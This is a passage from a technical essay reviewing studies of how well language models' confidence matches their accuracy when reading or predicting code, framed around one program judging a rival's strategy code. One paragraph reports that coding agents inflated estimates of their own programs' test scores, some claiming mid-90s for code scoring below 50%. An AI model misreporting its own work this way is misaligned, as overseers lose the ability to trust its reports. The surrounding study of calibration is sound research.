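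Phrasing can still matter in the second reply. A model might put 0.45 on "True", 0.15 on "False" and the rest on variants such as lower-case "true". Spiess and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False", which would give 0.75 here. Normalising in this way cut GPT-3.5's ECE on HumanEval from 0.37 to 0.19. But when GPT-3.5 repaired one-line bugs, normalising lowered the skill score from 0.05 to −0.30.

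Results improved when the prompt included five earlier line completions and whether each had passed its tests. The skill score was −0.29 with randomly chosen examples and 0.08 with examples similar to the current case. Platt scaling raised the latter to 0.15, the best result on that task. A could similarly use programs it has already played against as examples. But the method picks examples by comparing text, so if a program copies a familiar cooperative strategy and changes one condition, the retrieved examples might make the reader more confident in the wrong verdict.

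The model may not re-examine the code when asked the second question. If it misread a loop the first time, it can do so again, and if it reasons before answering "yes", the probability of that token can get close to 1 for the same reason as before.

### Stated confidence and longer reasoning

Stated confidence needs no token probabilities, so it works with any model that can follow an instruction to state its confidence. But it was nearly useless in the study by Spiess and colleagues, where its skill score never rose above 0.02 across three models and all the coding tasks, even after Platt scaling.

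Bouchard and colleagues tested newer models on Python, Java and SQL problems. The models chose one of six confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the researchers mapped to numbers from 0 to 1. AUROC ranged from 0.535 to 0.795 across models and languages. With only six levels, many programs get the same score, which limits how finely the scores can rank them.

Models can also fail to act on low confidence when a prompt asks them to. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their four models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". In one task, OpenCoder had to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, but it wrote code that checks for a sum of two squares. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other models, though they don't say how often.

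Longer reasoning could make a model's stated confidence better or worse calibrated. A model working through a program may reach a branch it can't resolve and lower its confidence number. It may also write a long, fluent argument for the wrong verdict, which then becomes part of the text it uses to produce the number.

Bouchard and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, which doesn't by default. On Python, Gemini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.060, against 0.303 for GPT-4o. But Gemini solved 91% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 56%, so high confidence was much closer to Gemini's actual accuracy. On Java, where their accuracies were close (53% and 57%), Gemini had the worse ECE, at 0.425 to GPT-4o's 0.342, and the worse AUROC, at 0.548 to 0.592. Gemini's advantage on Python therefore seems to come from its higher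 accuracy.

This is weak evidence about reasoning, since the two models differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary the length of the reasoning while keeping the model and questions fixed. Bouchard and colleagues did not do this, and Spiess and colleagues left reasoning prompts to future work. For code, these studies give no reason to put more trust in a stated confidence of 95% when it follows a long argument.

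### Sample agreement

Sample agreement avoids the problem of the nearly certain answer token because the model reasons afresh for each answer. In the example above, about seven attempts in ten would end in "no", so the agreement would be close to 0.70, the same as the sum over reasoning chains. The method needs no token probabilities, but ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation as one. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.14 for ten samples when the true rate is 0.70.

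For a yes-or-no verdict, A only has to count the answers. Comparing generated programs is harder, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Bouchard and colleagues first tried grouping programs with a model built to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The model put nearly all the programs into one group, even when they behaved differently. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs.

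They generated one original program and ten further samples for each problem. The simplest score is the share of the ten that match the original. Functional entropy instead sorts all eleven programs into groups that behave alike and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)}{\log 11}$$

P(C) is the share of programs in group C. For groups of eight, two and one programs, the confidence is about 0.68. Measures based on such grouping had the best AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Five samples were enough for most of the gain.

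Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't reveal mistakes that the model repeats. Rathnasuriya and Yang had their models attempt each of 378 MBPP+ problems fifty times, and CodeLlama never solved about 90 of them. The fifty failures on a problem could be fifty different wrong programs, in which case low agreement would have given a warning. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if a model gets it wrong fifty times, all fifty answers will agree.

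### Comparing the sources on the same programs

Bouchard and colleagues applied most of these measures to the same 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. The last row of the table is a constant forecast equal to each model's accuracy, 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% for GPT-4o.

| Source of confidence | Gemini AUROC | Gemini ECE | Gemini Brier | GPT-4o AUROC | GPT-4o ECE | GPT-4o Brier |
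|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.580 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.729 | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.705 | 0.501 | 0.485 |
| Entropy of the most uncertain token, rescaled | 0.770 | 0.538 | 0.371 | 0.768 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.815 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.824 | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.716 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.681 | 0.303 | 0.302 |
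| Sample agreement | 0.826 | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.856 | 0.117 | 0.165 |
| Functional entropy, rescaled | 0.829 | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.855 | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Constant forecast | 0.500 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.246 |

Gemini's length-normalised probability has an ECE of only 0.015 but hardly separates its correct programs from its incorrect ones. Its minimum token probability separates them fairly well but is far too low to use as the probability that a program is correct, because even a correct program usually contains at least one improbable token.

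Sample agreement and functional entropy have the best AUROC for both models. For GPT-4o, they are also the only measures in the table that beat the constant forecast on the Brier score, with skill scores of about 0.33 and 0.38. For Gemini, both do worse than the constant forecast, while stated confidence has a skill score of about 0.18. Gemini was right 91% of the time, and its sample agreement was too low to match. One likely contributor is the judge, which wrongly separated 10 to 18% of Python programs from others that behaved the same. Scaling might fix this, since agreement already ranks programs well. Scaling can improve GPT-4o's stated confidence less, because it ranks programs less well.

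### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small model that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a program is correct. It needs access to the hidden states, which in practice means an open-weight model, and it usually needs training examples with known outcomes.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues computed a confidence score from a model's hidden states. They took pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, put each program into a prompt, and subtracted one program's hidden states at the last token from the other's. They used the main direction in which these differences vary as the correctness direction, and a new program scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it. For four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score picked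 out correct programs better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. The candidate programs included human reference solutions, so the experiment is closer to reading someone else's code than the other experiments are.

The advantage was modest. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that the earlier method's best accuracy was between 41 and 63% when choosing the one correct program out of four, where guessing gets 25%. Accuracy also depended heavily on which examples were used to build the direction. The researchers tried 576 configurations, and the best prompt, token position and model differed between the two benchmarks.

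They also suspected that the probe was picking up irrelevant differences in style, so they made new pairs that differed only in the bug, such as `a + b` changed to `a - b`. A direction built from these pairs separated them very accurately on BigCodeBench but did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. That is discouraging for A, because A's rival could write any kind of bug or betrayal.

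Probes can also predict success before the model writes any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The AUROC was 0.881, or 0.842 after adjusting for prompt length. The model has not yet made a mistake to detect, so the probe presumably detects how hard the task is for this model. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), probes on models that edit code over many steps detected, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, whether the current code passed its tests. They also predicted the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance.

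A successful probe does not show that the model can use the same information when it states its confidence. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that some of the success may come from what the probe itself learned, and that the model's later layers may be unable to extract what the probe extracts.

### From writing code to reading a rival's program

A's confidence number should be the probability of its verdict, which can be a single word. It doesn't depend on the probability of B's program text, which measures how ordinary the code looks, so the weakness of token probabilities in generated code matters less for A. But when A reasons before giving a verdict, the verdict's probability is still close to 1, because this effect comes from how models generate text, regardless of who wrote the program.

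Sample agreement should be easier to use for reading, because A can count verdicts and needs no judge of equivalence. Functional entropy would need adjusting, because the formula above divides by the entropy of eleven different answers, while only two verdicts are possible. The formula therefore gives a six-to-five split among eleven answers a confidence of 0.71. Dividing by log 2 instead would bring the confidence close to zero. That makes sense as a measure of agreement but not as a probability, which should be about 0.5 for an even split.

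The judge in that study is also a reader, since it predicts whether two programs behave alike without running them. Bouchard and colleagues checked its judgements that two programs were equivalent by running the programs, and 93 to 97% of those judgements were correct. This is encouraging for A, although the judge did not report its confidence and nobody had written the programs to fool it.

The error rates themselves should not carry over. A program can be wrong in many ways, while a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time if the two answers are equally common. Judging one's own code also differs from judging a rival's. A model that misunderstands the task may write a wrong program and then approve it for the same reason. A model judging a rival's code doesn't start with the rival's misunderstanding, but the rival may have written the program to be misread.

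A correction fitted on one task can also make confidence numbers worse on another. When Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on one set of function-writing problems and applied it to another, GPT-3.5's skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they applied a correction fitted on line completions to function writing, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Scaling needed more than 64 labelled examples before the skill score turned positive, and it kept improving into the hundreds. A would need a similar number of judgements about strategy programs whose behaviour it has since observed, and those programs would have to come from rivals like the ones it expects to meet.

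## Confidence when predicting outputs, paths and variable values

Wang and colleagues asked language models what existing Python functions would do and how confident they were in each answer. This is closer to A's situation than the experiments on generated code, because the models were predicting the behaviour of code they had not written.

### Six kinds of question about short functions

The questions came from two benchmarks, REval and CRUXEval. REval has 3,152 test points built on 154 pieces of code, and each tests a prediction of one of four things: whether a given line runs, what type and value a variable has after a line, which statement runs next after a breakpoint, or what the code outputs. CRUXEval has 800 short Python functions that a model generated. For each function, the model being tested either predicts the output from the input or finds an input that would produce a given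 output.

One REval question uses a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The list is 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 2.2 and the threshold is 0.05. The prompt asks whether the line `return True` runs and, if it does, what value the variable `distance` has afterwards. The two closest numbers are 0.2 apart, so the line never runs and the correct answer is "Nil". In the diagram that explains the study's method, the model answers 0.1 with 70% confidence. (The diagram may be only an illustration, but the results contain plenty of mistakes like it.)

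The six models were DeepSeek-V3 (called DeepSeek-Chat in the study), DeepSeek-R1 (called DeepSeek-Reasoner), three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek-Reasoner writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek-Chat does not. Wang and colleagues used a single prompt to request both the answer and a "well-calibrated percent probability" that it was correct, so all the results concern stated confidence. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for the models that supported it.

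The Brier scores of the stated confidences were:

| Model | Does a line run? | Variable value | Next statement | Output (REval) | Input (CRUXEval) | Output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.032 | 0.099 | 0.232 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.093 | 0.182 | 0.326 | 0.105 | 0.201 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.046 | 0.114 | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.048 | 0.121 | 0.319 | 0.048 | 0.388 | 0.420 |
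| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.185 | 0.407 | 0.577 | 0.303 | 0.384 | 0.418 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.317 | 0.613 | 0.764 | 0.277 | 0.654 | 0.477 |

(The article's prose disagrees with its results table in a few places. For example, it attributes DeepSeek-Chat's CRUXEval scores to DeepSeek-Reasoner. The figures here follow the table.)

DeepSeek-Reasoner has the lowest Brier score in all six columns, by a wide margin on CRUXEval and a much smaller one on REval. On REval, every model did worst at predicting which statement would run next.

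### How confident and how accurate the models were

A Brier score depends on both accuracy and confidence, and the results table lists neither separately. The estimates of each below are calculated from the published scores and are not reported by Wang and colleagues.

Take GPT-3.5 on the next statement, where its Brier score B is 0.764. The study's Performance Score, PS, compares B with a baseline built from the model's average confidence p̄, so PS = 1 − B / (p̄(1 − p̄)). GPT-3.5's score was −15.122, which gives

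$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{B}{1-PS} = \frac{0.764}{16.122} \approx 0.047,$$

and so p̄ is about 0.95. (An average of 5% also solves the equation, but then GPT-3.5 would have been right about 84% of the time while claiming to be almost certainly wrong.)

The study's "ECE" is the mean absolute difference, which rewards overconfidence, but it is useful here. For any single answer, right or wrong, the absolute difference minus the squared difference equals c(1 − c). GPT-3.5's mean absolute difference was 0.807, so c(1 − c) averages 0.807 − 0.764 = 0.043. Subtracting this from 0.047 gives the variance of the confidences, about 0.004, or a standard deviation of six or seven percentage points. GPT-3.5 therefore gave nearly the same confidence every time. If it was always exactly 0.95 and a share a of the answers were right, then

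$$0.05a + 0.95(1-a) = 0.807,$$

which gives a ≈ 0.16. GPT-3.5 claimed 95% confidence and was right about one time in six.

The scores after Platt scaling provide a second way to estimate accuracy, because scaling pulls average confidence towards the share of correct answers. This method also gives about 16% for GPT-3.5, and the accuracies for the other models come from it.

| Model | Next statement: confidence | Next statement: accuracy | CRUXEval output: confidence | CRUXEval output: accuracy |
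|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 93% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 63% | 90% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 62% | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93% | 63% | 92% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89% | 33% | 79% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 16% | 93% | 45% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner appears very well calibrated when predicting CRUXEval outputs, with confidence and accuracy both about 98%. When it predicts the next statement, its accuracy is about 25 points lower, but its confidence is only about 5 points lower. DeepSeek-Chat was just as confident on that task and was right less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes confidence more reliable, but much of the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy, since confidence was already high.

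On CRUXEval outputs, DeepSeek-Reasoner's confidence does better than a constant forecast equal to its own accuracy, with a skill score of about 0.2. DeepSeek-Chat's confidence does worse than the same kind of forecast, with a score of about −0.15. When the task is to predict the next statement, both scores are negative, at about −0.2 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and −0.4 for DeepSeek-Chat. DeepSeek-Reasoner got fewer than twenty of the 800 outputs wrong, so its score of 0.2 could easily change with another set of functions.

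DeepSeek-Reasoner got about 97% of REval's outputs right but only 73% of the next statements, which is odd because tracing a function to its output means following the statements in order. It may have miscounted the lines. It may also have inferred some outputs from what a function was evidently meant to do, which would be worse for A because a rival can give a function a misleading name. In either case, A should ask the reader which move B's program will make, and should not treat confidence about the move as confidence about the path the program takes.

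### Asking the model to doubt its answer

Wang and colleagues tried two prompts for improving the model's confidence estimate after it had answered. The reassess prompt continues the conversation and tells the model to imagine that its answer was wrong, consider possible reasons without writing them down, and state its confidence again. The reflective prompt goes to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees the question and the answer but none of the earlier conversation. This prompt attributes the answer to "someone", so the copy is not judging an answer presented as its own.

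Neither prompt helped consistently. Across the 36 combinations of model and task, the reassessment prompt improved the Brier score in 16, worsened it in 18 and left it unchanged in 2. The fresh-copy prompt improved it in 18 and worsened it in 18.

Telling a model to reassess its answer by imagining that it is wrong mostly helped models that were badly overconfident. It improved GPT-3.5's Brier score (lower is better) on all six tasks, including a drop from 0.764 to 0.415 on predicting the next statement. But Qwen3-32B was right about 95% of the time when predicting whether a line runs, and reassessing cut its average confidence there from about 93% to about 50%, which raised its Brier score from 0.046 to 0.256. DeepSeek-Reasoner did not improve on any task. The instruction seems to lower a model's confidence whether or not the model is wrong, so whoever uses it would need to know beforehand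 that the model was overconfident.

The fresh copy usually changed confidence less. On CRUXEval outputs, it improved Qwen3-14B's Brier score from 0.420 to 0.300 and DeepSeek-Reasoner's from 0.017 to 0.014. A small model that can't work out a function's output the first time has little to gain from a second pass, and the fresh copy worsened Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.418 to 0.555.

### What Platt scaling can and cannot correct

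Platt scaling replaces each confidence c with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}.$$

The numbers α and β are the same for every answer. The fitting procedure chooses them to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i \log c'_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c'_i)\bigr].$$

After fitting, the average adjusted confidence c′ equals accuracy on the answers used for fitting, because the derivative with respect to β is zero at the minimum, which makes the sum of c′ − y zero. If GPT-3.5 gave a confidence of 0.95 for every next-statement prediction and was right 16% of the time, fitting would give α and β such that 0.95α + β = log(0.16/0.84) ≈ −1.66, and every 0.95 would become 0.16.

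Wang and colleagues split each task's answers into five parts, fitted the curve on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. This avoided testing a curve on the answers used to fit it.

Scaling the original confidences lowered the Brier score in 28 of the 36 combinations, raised it in 4 and left it unchanged in 4. DeepSeek-Chat's score on CRUXEval outputs fell from 0.257 to 0.202. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rose slightly, from 0.017 to 0.019, because there was little to correct. GPT-3.5's score for predicting the next statement improved the most, from 0.764 to 0.136, but a constant forecast of 16% would score about 0.134. Scaling removed the model's false confidence, but the scaled confidences gave no information about which answers were right.

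Scaling can improve a model's Brier score while worsening its mean absolute difference. When DeepSeek-Chat predicted whether a line would run, scaling improved its Brier score from 0.093 to 0.091 but raised its mean absolute difference from 0.143 to 0.181. The article's text describes that rise as a decrease.

After scaling, average confidence is close to accuracy, so the Performance Score nearly equals the ordinary skill score. It reached 0.05, the German weather service's minimum for a good forecast, in only 13 of the 36 combinations.

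The reason is that one curve applies to every answer. If α is positive, the curve always rises, so answers keep their order by confidence and the AUROC stays the same, although fitting five slightly different curves can shuffle the order a little between parts. Two answers that both had 95% confidence stay tied. If α is negative, the curve reverses the order, which helps only when a model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers. This seems to have happened when Qwen3-1.7B predicted the next statement. By the same arithmetic as before, its confidence averaged about 92% when it was wrong and 85% when it was right, and its scaled skill of 0.16 was the highest of the 36.

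If scaling leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, a developer can still pick out the same seventy most confident answers in a hundred. Wang and colleagues worry that scaled confidences bunch together, making it harder to tell safe answers from risky ones, but the narrow range reflects how little information the original confidences gave about individual answers.

Scaling also gives a fairer test of the fresh copy, because it removes differences in overall confidence. On CRUXEval outputs, the fresh copy's confidence had a better Brier score after scaling than the original confidence did for five of the six models. Qwen3-14B improved most, from 0.246 to 0.200. On REval the results were mixed. For predicting outputs, a second call to the model followed by scaling looks worthwhile if A has enough past judgements to fit the curve.

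### How far these results carry

GPT-3.5 was the only closed model in the study, and it was already old. Its scores are far too little evidence for Wang and colleagues to infer that open models' confidence has become more reliable than that of closed models. They also used a single prompt template, and the functions were short, served one purpose each and were not written to deceive a reader.

The data also has a few warning signs, so small differences between tasks or models shouldn't carry much weight. Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-Reasoner have identical fresh-copy scores on REval outputs in all three measures, which looks like a copying mistake. Qwen3-14B also seems to have predicted about 95% of outputs correctly on REval but only half on CRUXEval. Perhaps the models had seen REval's functions in training, or the Qwen3 models used their optional reasoning mode on only one of the benchmarks.

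Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. On *ConfidenceBench*, a general test of calibration, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 76% and a Brier score of 0.103, giving a skill of about 0.44, compared with about −0.03 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. This is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence of how well models judge their confidence when reading code.

### Deciding when to run the program

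Two studies from 2026 measured confidence in predictions about machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 500,000 programs that AI agents had written for 17 tasks, and on the results of running them. The trained model predicts a new program's error messages, training logs and final score. Its first token gives the type of error or indicates that there won't be one, and the probability of that token serves as the confidence. The model doesn't reason before writing this token, so earlier reasoning can't raise the probability towards 1.

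On 1,700 new programs, the trained model's predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. Ko and colleagues sorted the programs into five equal groups by confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for the error type, the full output and the final score, even though the confidence was computed from the error type alone. This is evidence that the confidence helps separate correct predictions from wrong ones, but not that it matches the actual accuracy, as calibration requires.

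An agent can still use such a confidence score to decide which programs to run. Ko and colleagues ran a program if the confidence was below a threshold, and usually relied on the prediction otherwise. The threshold was 0.50 for programs that the model expected to succeed. For programs that it expected to fail, the threshold was 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the search method, because a crash usually takes only seconds to confirm. This cut actual running time by 30 to 40% while roughly maintaining the agents' results. In a separate test with one search method, using the thresholds took 19% less running time than skipping programs at random, with similar final results, so the confidence scores accounted for some of the saving.

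A could run B's code in a sandbox only when the reader's confidence is low. But A would need a reader trained on programs like B's. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of training, only 53.3% of outputs matched.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested general models with no special training. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and GPT-5.1 judged which of two machine-learning programs would score better and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues call the confidence well calibrated because accuracy rose with it, but this mainly shows discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones). The researchers' agent used a confidence threshold of 0.7 when choosing which program to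 run.

### Numerical estimates of performance

Recent models have done worse when estimating how well something will perform. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models gave ranges for the performance of algorithms. GPT-5's ranges were correct 15.4% of the time and Gemini 3's 13.0%, while randomly chosen ranges were correct 36.5% of the time. Only Claude beat the random ranges, with 39.4%. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026), models estimated how much time and memory software tests would use, and most overestimated by a factor of ten or more. (The paper calls this calibration too, but it concerns the size of the estimates and not the probability of being right.)

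Models also overrate programs they have written. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate what their programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates had little correlation with the real scores. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50%. These are estimates of a score for generated code, so they aren't directly comparable with confidence in a judgment about what a program will do, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models are no longer overconfident.

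### Errors that depend on the verdict

Other studies from 2026 recorded models' verdicts but not their confidence, and the error patterns suggest where a single correction for all verdicts would fail. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short Python programs and asked whether the two always behave alike. Qwen3-235B was right on 99.69% of 4,500 pairs. GPT-4.1-nano was right on only 55.49% because it nearly always answered no. It recognised 99.33% of the pairs that differed but only 11.64% of those that were equivalent.

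Half the pairs were equivalent, so if every response contained a verdict, GPT-4.1-nano's rare "yes" was right about 95% of the time and its "no" about 53%. A well-calibrated model with these accuracies would state much higher confidence for "yes" than for "no". Platt scaling fitted to both verdicts together can't produce that difference if the original confidence is the same for both, so A should fit separate curves for "cooperates" and "defects" if it has enough data.

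Models can also be biased in the more dangerous direction, towards assuming that code works. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* asked models whether tests from real software projects would pass. When GPT-5.4 predicted a failure, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught only 24% of the tests that failed. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 35% and GPT-5.5 caught 74%. A model that assumes software works may also assume that a strategy cooperates. It would then wrongly accept uncooperative strategies more often than it missed chances to cooperate.

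The reader can also reach a correct verdict without understanding the code. Mistral-Small-24B answered 94.71% of Saghatchian and colleagues' equivalence questions correctly, but when two programs differed, it identified the change responsible only 54.44% of the time. Before relying on a confident verdict, A could ask the reader which line makes B's program defect and check the answer.

The type of data also matters. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested a model trained to predict a program's variables after every step. It got 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs right, but strings made up 46% of the outputs and 73% of its wrong predictions. In one case, it wrongly identified a piece of text as part of a longer string. Rahmani attributes such errors to the way models split text into tokens, since the same characters can become different tokens in a different context. A program that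 searches its rival's source code for a phrase depends on this kind of operation. A reader's record on programs that only count past moves may therefore overstate how far A can trust that reader on programs that read code.

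## Whether confidence falls as programs get longer and harder

A reader that works through a program step by step has more chances to make a mistake when the program runs for longer. Suppose it simulates each step correctly with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its accuracy after n steps is then

$$a(n) = p^n.$$

A yes-or-no verdict is more forgiving, because a reader that has lost track can still guess right. If a failed simulation leads to the right verdict half the time, accuracy is pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)/2. With p = 0.999, the two accuracies are:

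| Steps | Exact output right | Yes-or-no verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 68% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 50% |

A calibrated reader's confidence has to fall at the same rate as its accuracy. If a reader makes one mistake per thousand steps and states 95% for every exact output, it is calibrated only on programs of about 51 steps, and at 1,000 steps it is overconfident by 58 percentage points. To be calibrated, a reader also needs a good estimate of its own error rate. If the same reader assumed one mistake per two thousand steps, it would state 61% at 1,000 steps, where its accuracy is 37%. This misjudgement is hard to detect on short programs. B's example program executes four lines in each of ten rounds, or 40 steps, so the reader would state 98% when its accuracy was 96%.

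The model fails when the reader can skip steps. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, give the example of a program that loops over a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. If the string is "01" repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times and the total is 251,502. The totals after the first three repetitions are 2, 6 and 12, which fit the formula k(k + 1) for k repetitions. The formula also gives the correct final total, 501 × 502 = 251,502. A reader that spots this pattern needs only a few steps.

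Errors may also depend more on what a program contains than on its length. A model that misunderstands an operator can get a five-step program wrong as easily as a long one. If a model simulates half of all programs perfectly and has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right in the rest, its accuracy at 1,000 steps is about 50%, because it gets almost every program in the second group wrong.

### Accuracy on longer runs

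Chen and colleagues built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming-contest problems. In each case, a model predicted the program's final output for one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicted the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after the loop ended. The models could not run code or use other tools. With reasoning set to high, their accuracies were:

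| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Reasoning made a large difference. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted only 46.2% of the short-run outputs and 32.9% of the long-run outputs for which it gave an answer.

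Across these four models, 339 of the 1,372 pairs of answers on the Python programs went from right on the shorter input to wrong on the longer one, and only 26 went from wrong to right. The code was identical within each pair, so code length can't explain the drop in accuracy. But a longer run can also involve different branches, larger numbers and a longer answer, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

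The number of steps explained surprisingly little beyond the average gap between short and long runs. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic model to 8,721 predictions about Python programs, with separate baselines for each task and model. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the odds of a mistake by 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11. The simple model predicts a much larger effect. If accuracy is a, doubling the steps reduces it to a², so the odds of a mistake are multiplied by

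$$\frac{(1-a^2)/a^2}{(1-a)/a} = 1 + \frac{1}{a},$$

which is never less than 2. The same value of p clearly doesn't apply to every program. Perhaps the programs that run longest often repeat easy steps, or models find shortcuts through them.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, counted decisions instead of steps. A decision is a check on whether to continue a loop or take a branch, so ten passes through a loop with one simple `if` inside make twenty. The researchers asked 14 models to predict the outputs of CRUXEval's short functions on original and altered inputs. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% for runs with at most one decision to 33.7% for runs with more than 27, but it stayed between 45 and 48% from 4 to 27 decisions.

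Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, because its correct predictions tended to involve more decisions than its wrong ones. But it was right more than 99% of the time, so this pattern is based on roughly fifty mistakes, and the functions may have been too easy to show a decline.

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) introduced RE2-Bench, a benchmark that sorts Python problems into a simpler group and a more complex one using nine measures, including nesting and calls to outside libraries. All the complex problems came from real software projects. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 78.4% of outputs correctly in the simpler group but 44.4% in the complex group.

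Averaged over ten model settings, accuracy fell on every forward prediction task:

| Task | Simpler code | More complex code |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Predict the values in every loop | 41.1% | 20.2% |
| Predict every branch | 71.5% | 22.9% |

Some of the drop on branches comes from the scoring, because a program with more branches gives the model more chances to make a mistake. When Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for each branch, the score still fell from 75.7% to 48.8%. A score of 48.8% is poor, since guessing would earn 50% if both outcomes were equally common.

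Working backwards from a path to an input is a harder version of the task. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete path through a Python program and asked for an input that would make the program follow it. This resembles asking which history of moves would make B's program defect. On paths with fewer than 10 branch conditions, models with and without reasoning did about equally well. Between 10 and 50 conditions, the best reasoning models stayed above 60% accuracy, while the others fell below 40% once paths had more than 30. Beyond 50 conditions, every model was below 40% at most path lengths.

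Keeping count of loop iterations was part of the difficulty. The prompts numbered each iteration, and removing those numbers cut o4-mini's accuracy from 65.6% to 50.3%.

### Which measures of difficulty are useful

A model needs to recognise hard programs to lower its confidence on them. Several measures of difficulty might help, but some of the most relevant are hard to determine without running the code.

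| Measure | Evidence that it predicts mistakes | Visible in the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | Chen and colleagues did not test it | Yes |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Clear across very different programs, inconsistent among contest programs | Yes |
| Steps executed | More mistakes on longer runs, but a weak link within each task | Only if the loop limits are clear |
| Decisions taken | Highest accuracy with at most one decision, lowest with more than 27, little change from 4 to 27 | Only if the loop limits are clear |
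| Largest size of the program's state | Little evidence of a link once task and steps are taken into account | Partly |

Cyclomatic complexity measures how much a program branches. If a diagram of the program's possible paths has N nodes and E arrows, the complexity is E − N + 2. For simple code, this equals the number of branching conditions plus one, so B's example program, which has two `if` statements, has a complexity of 3.

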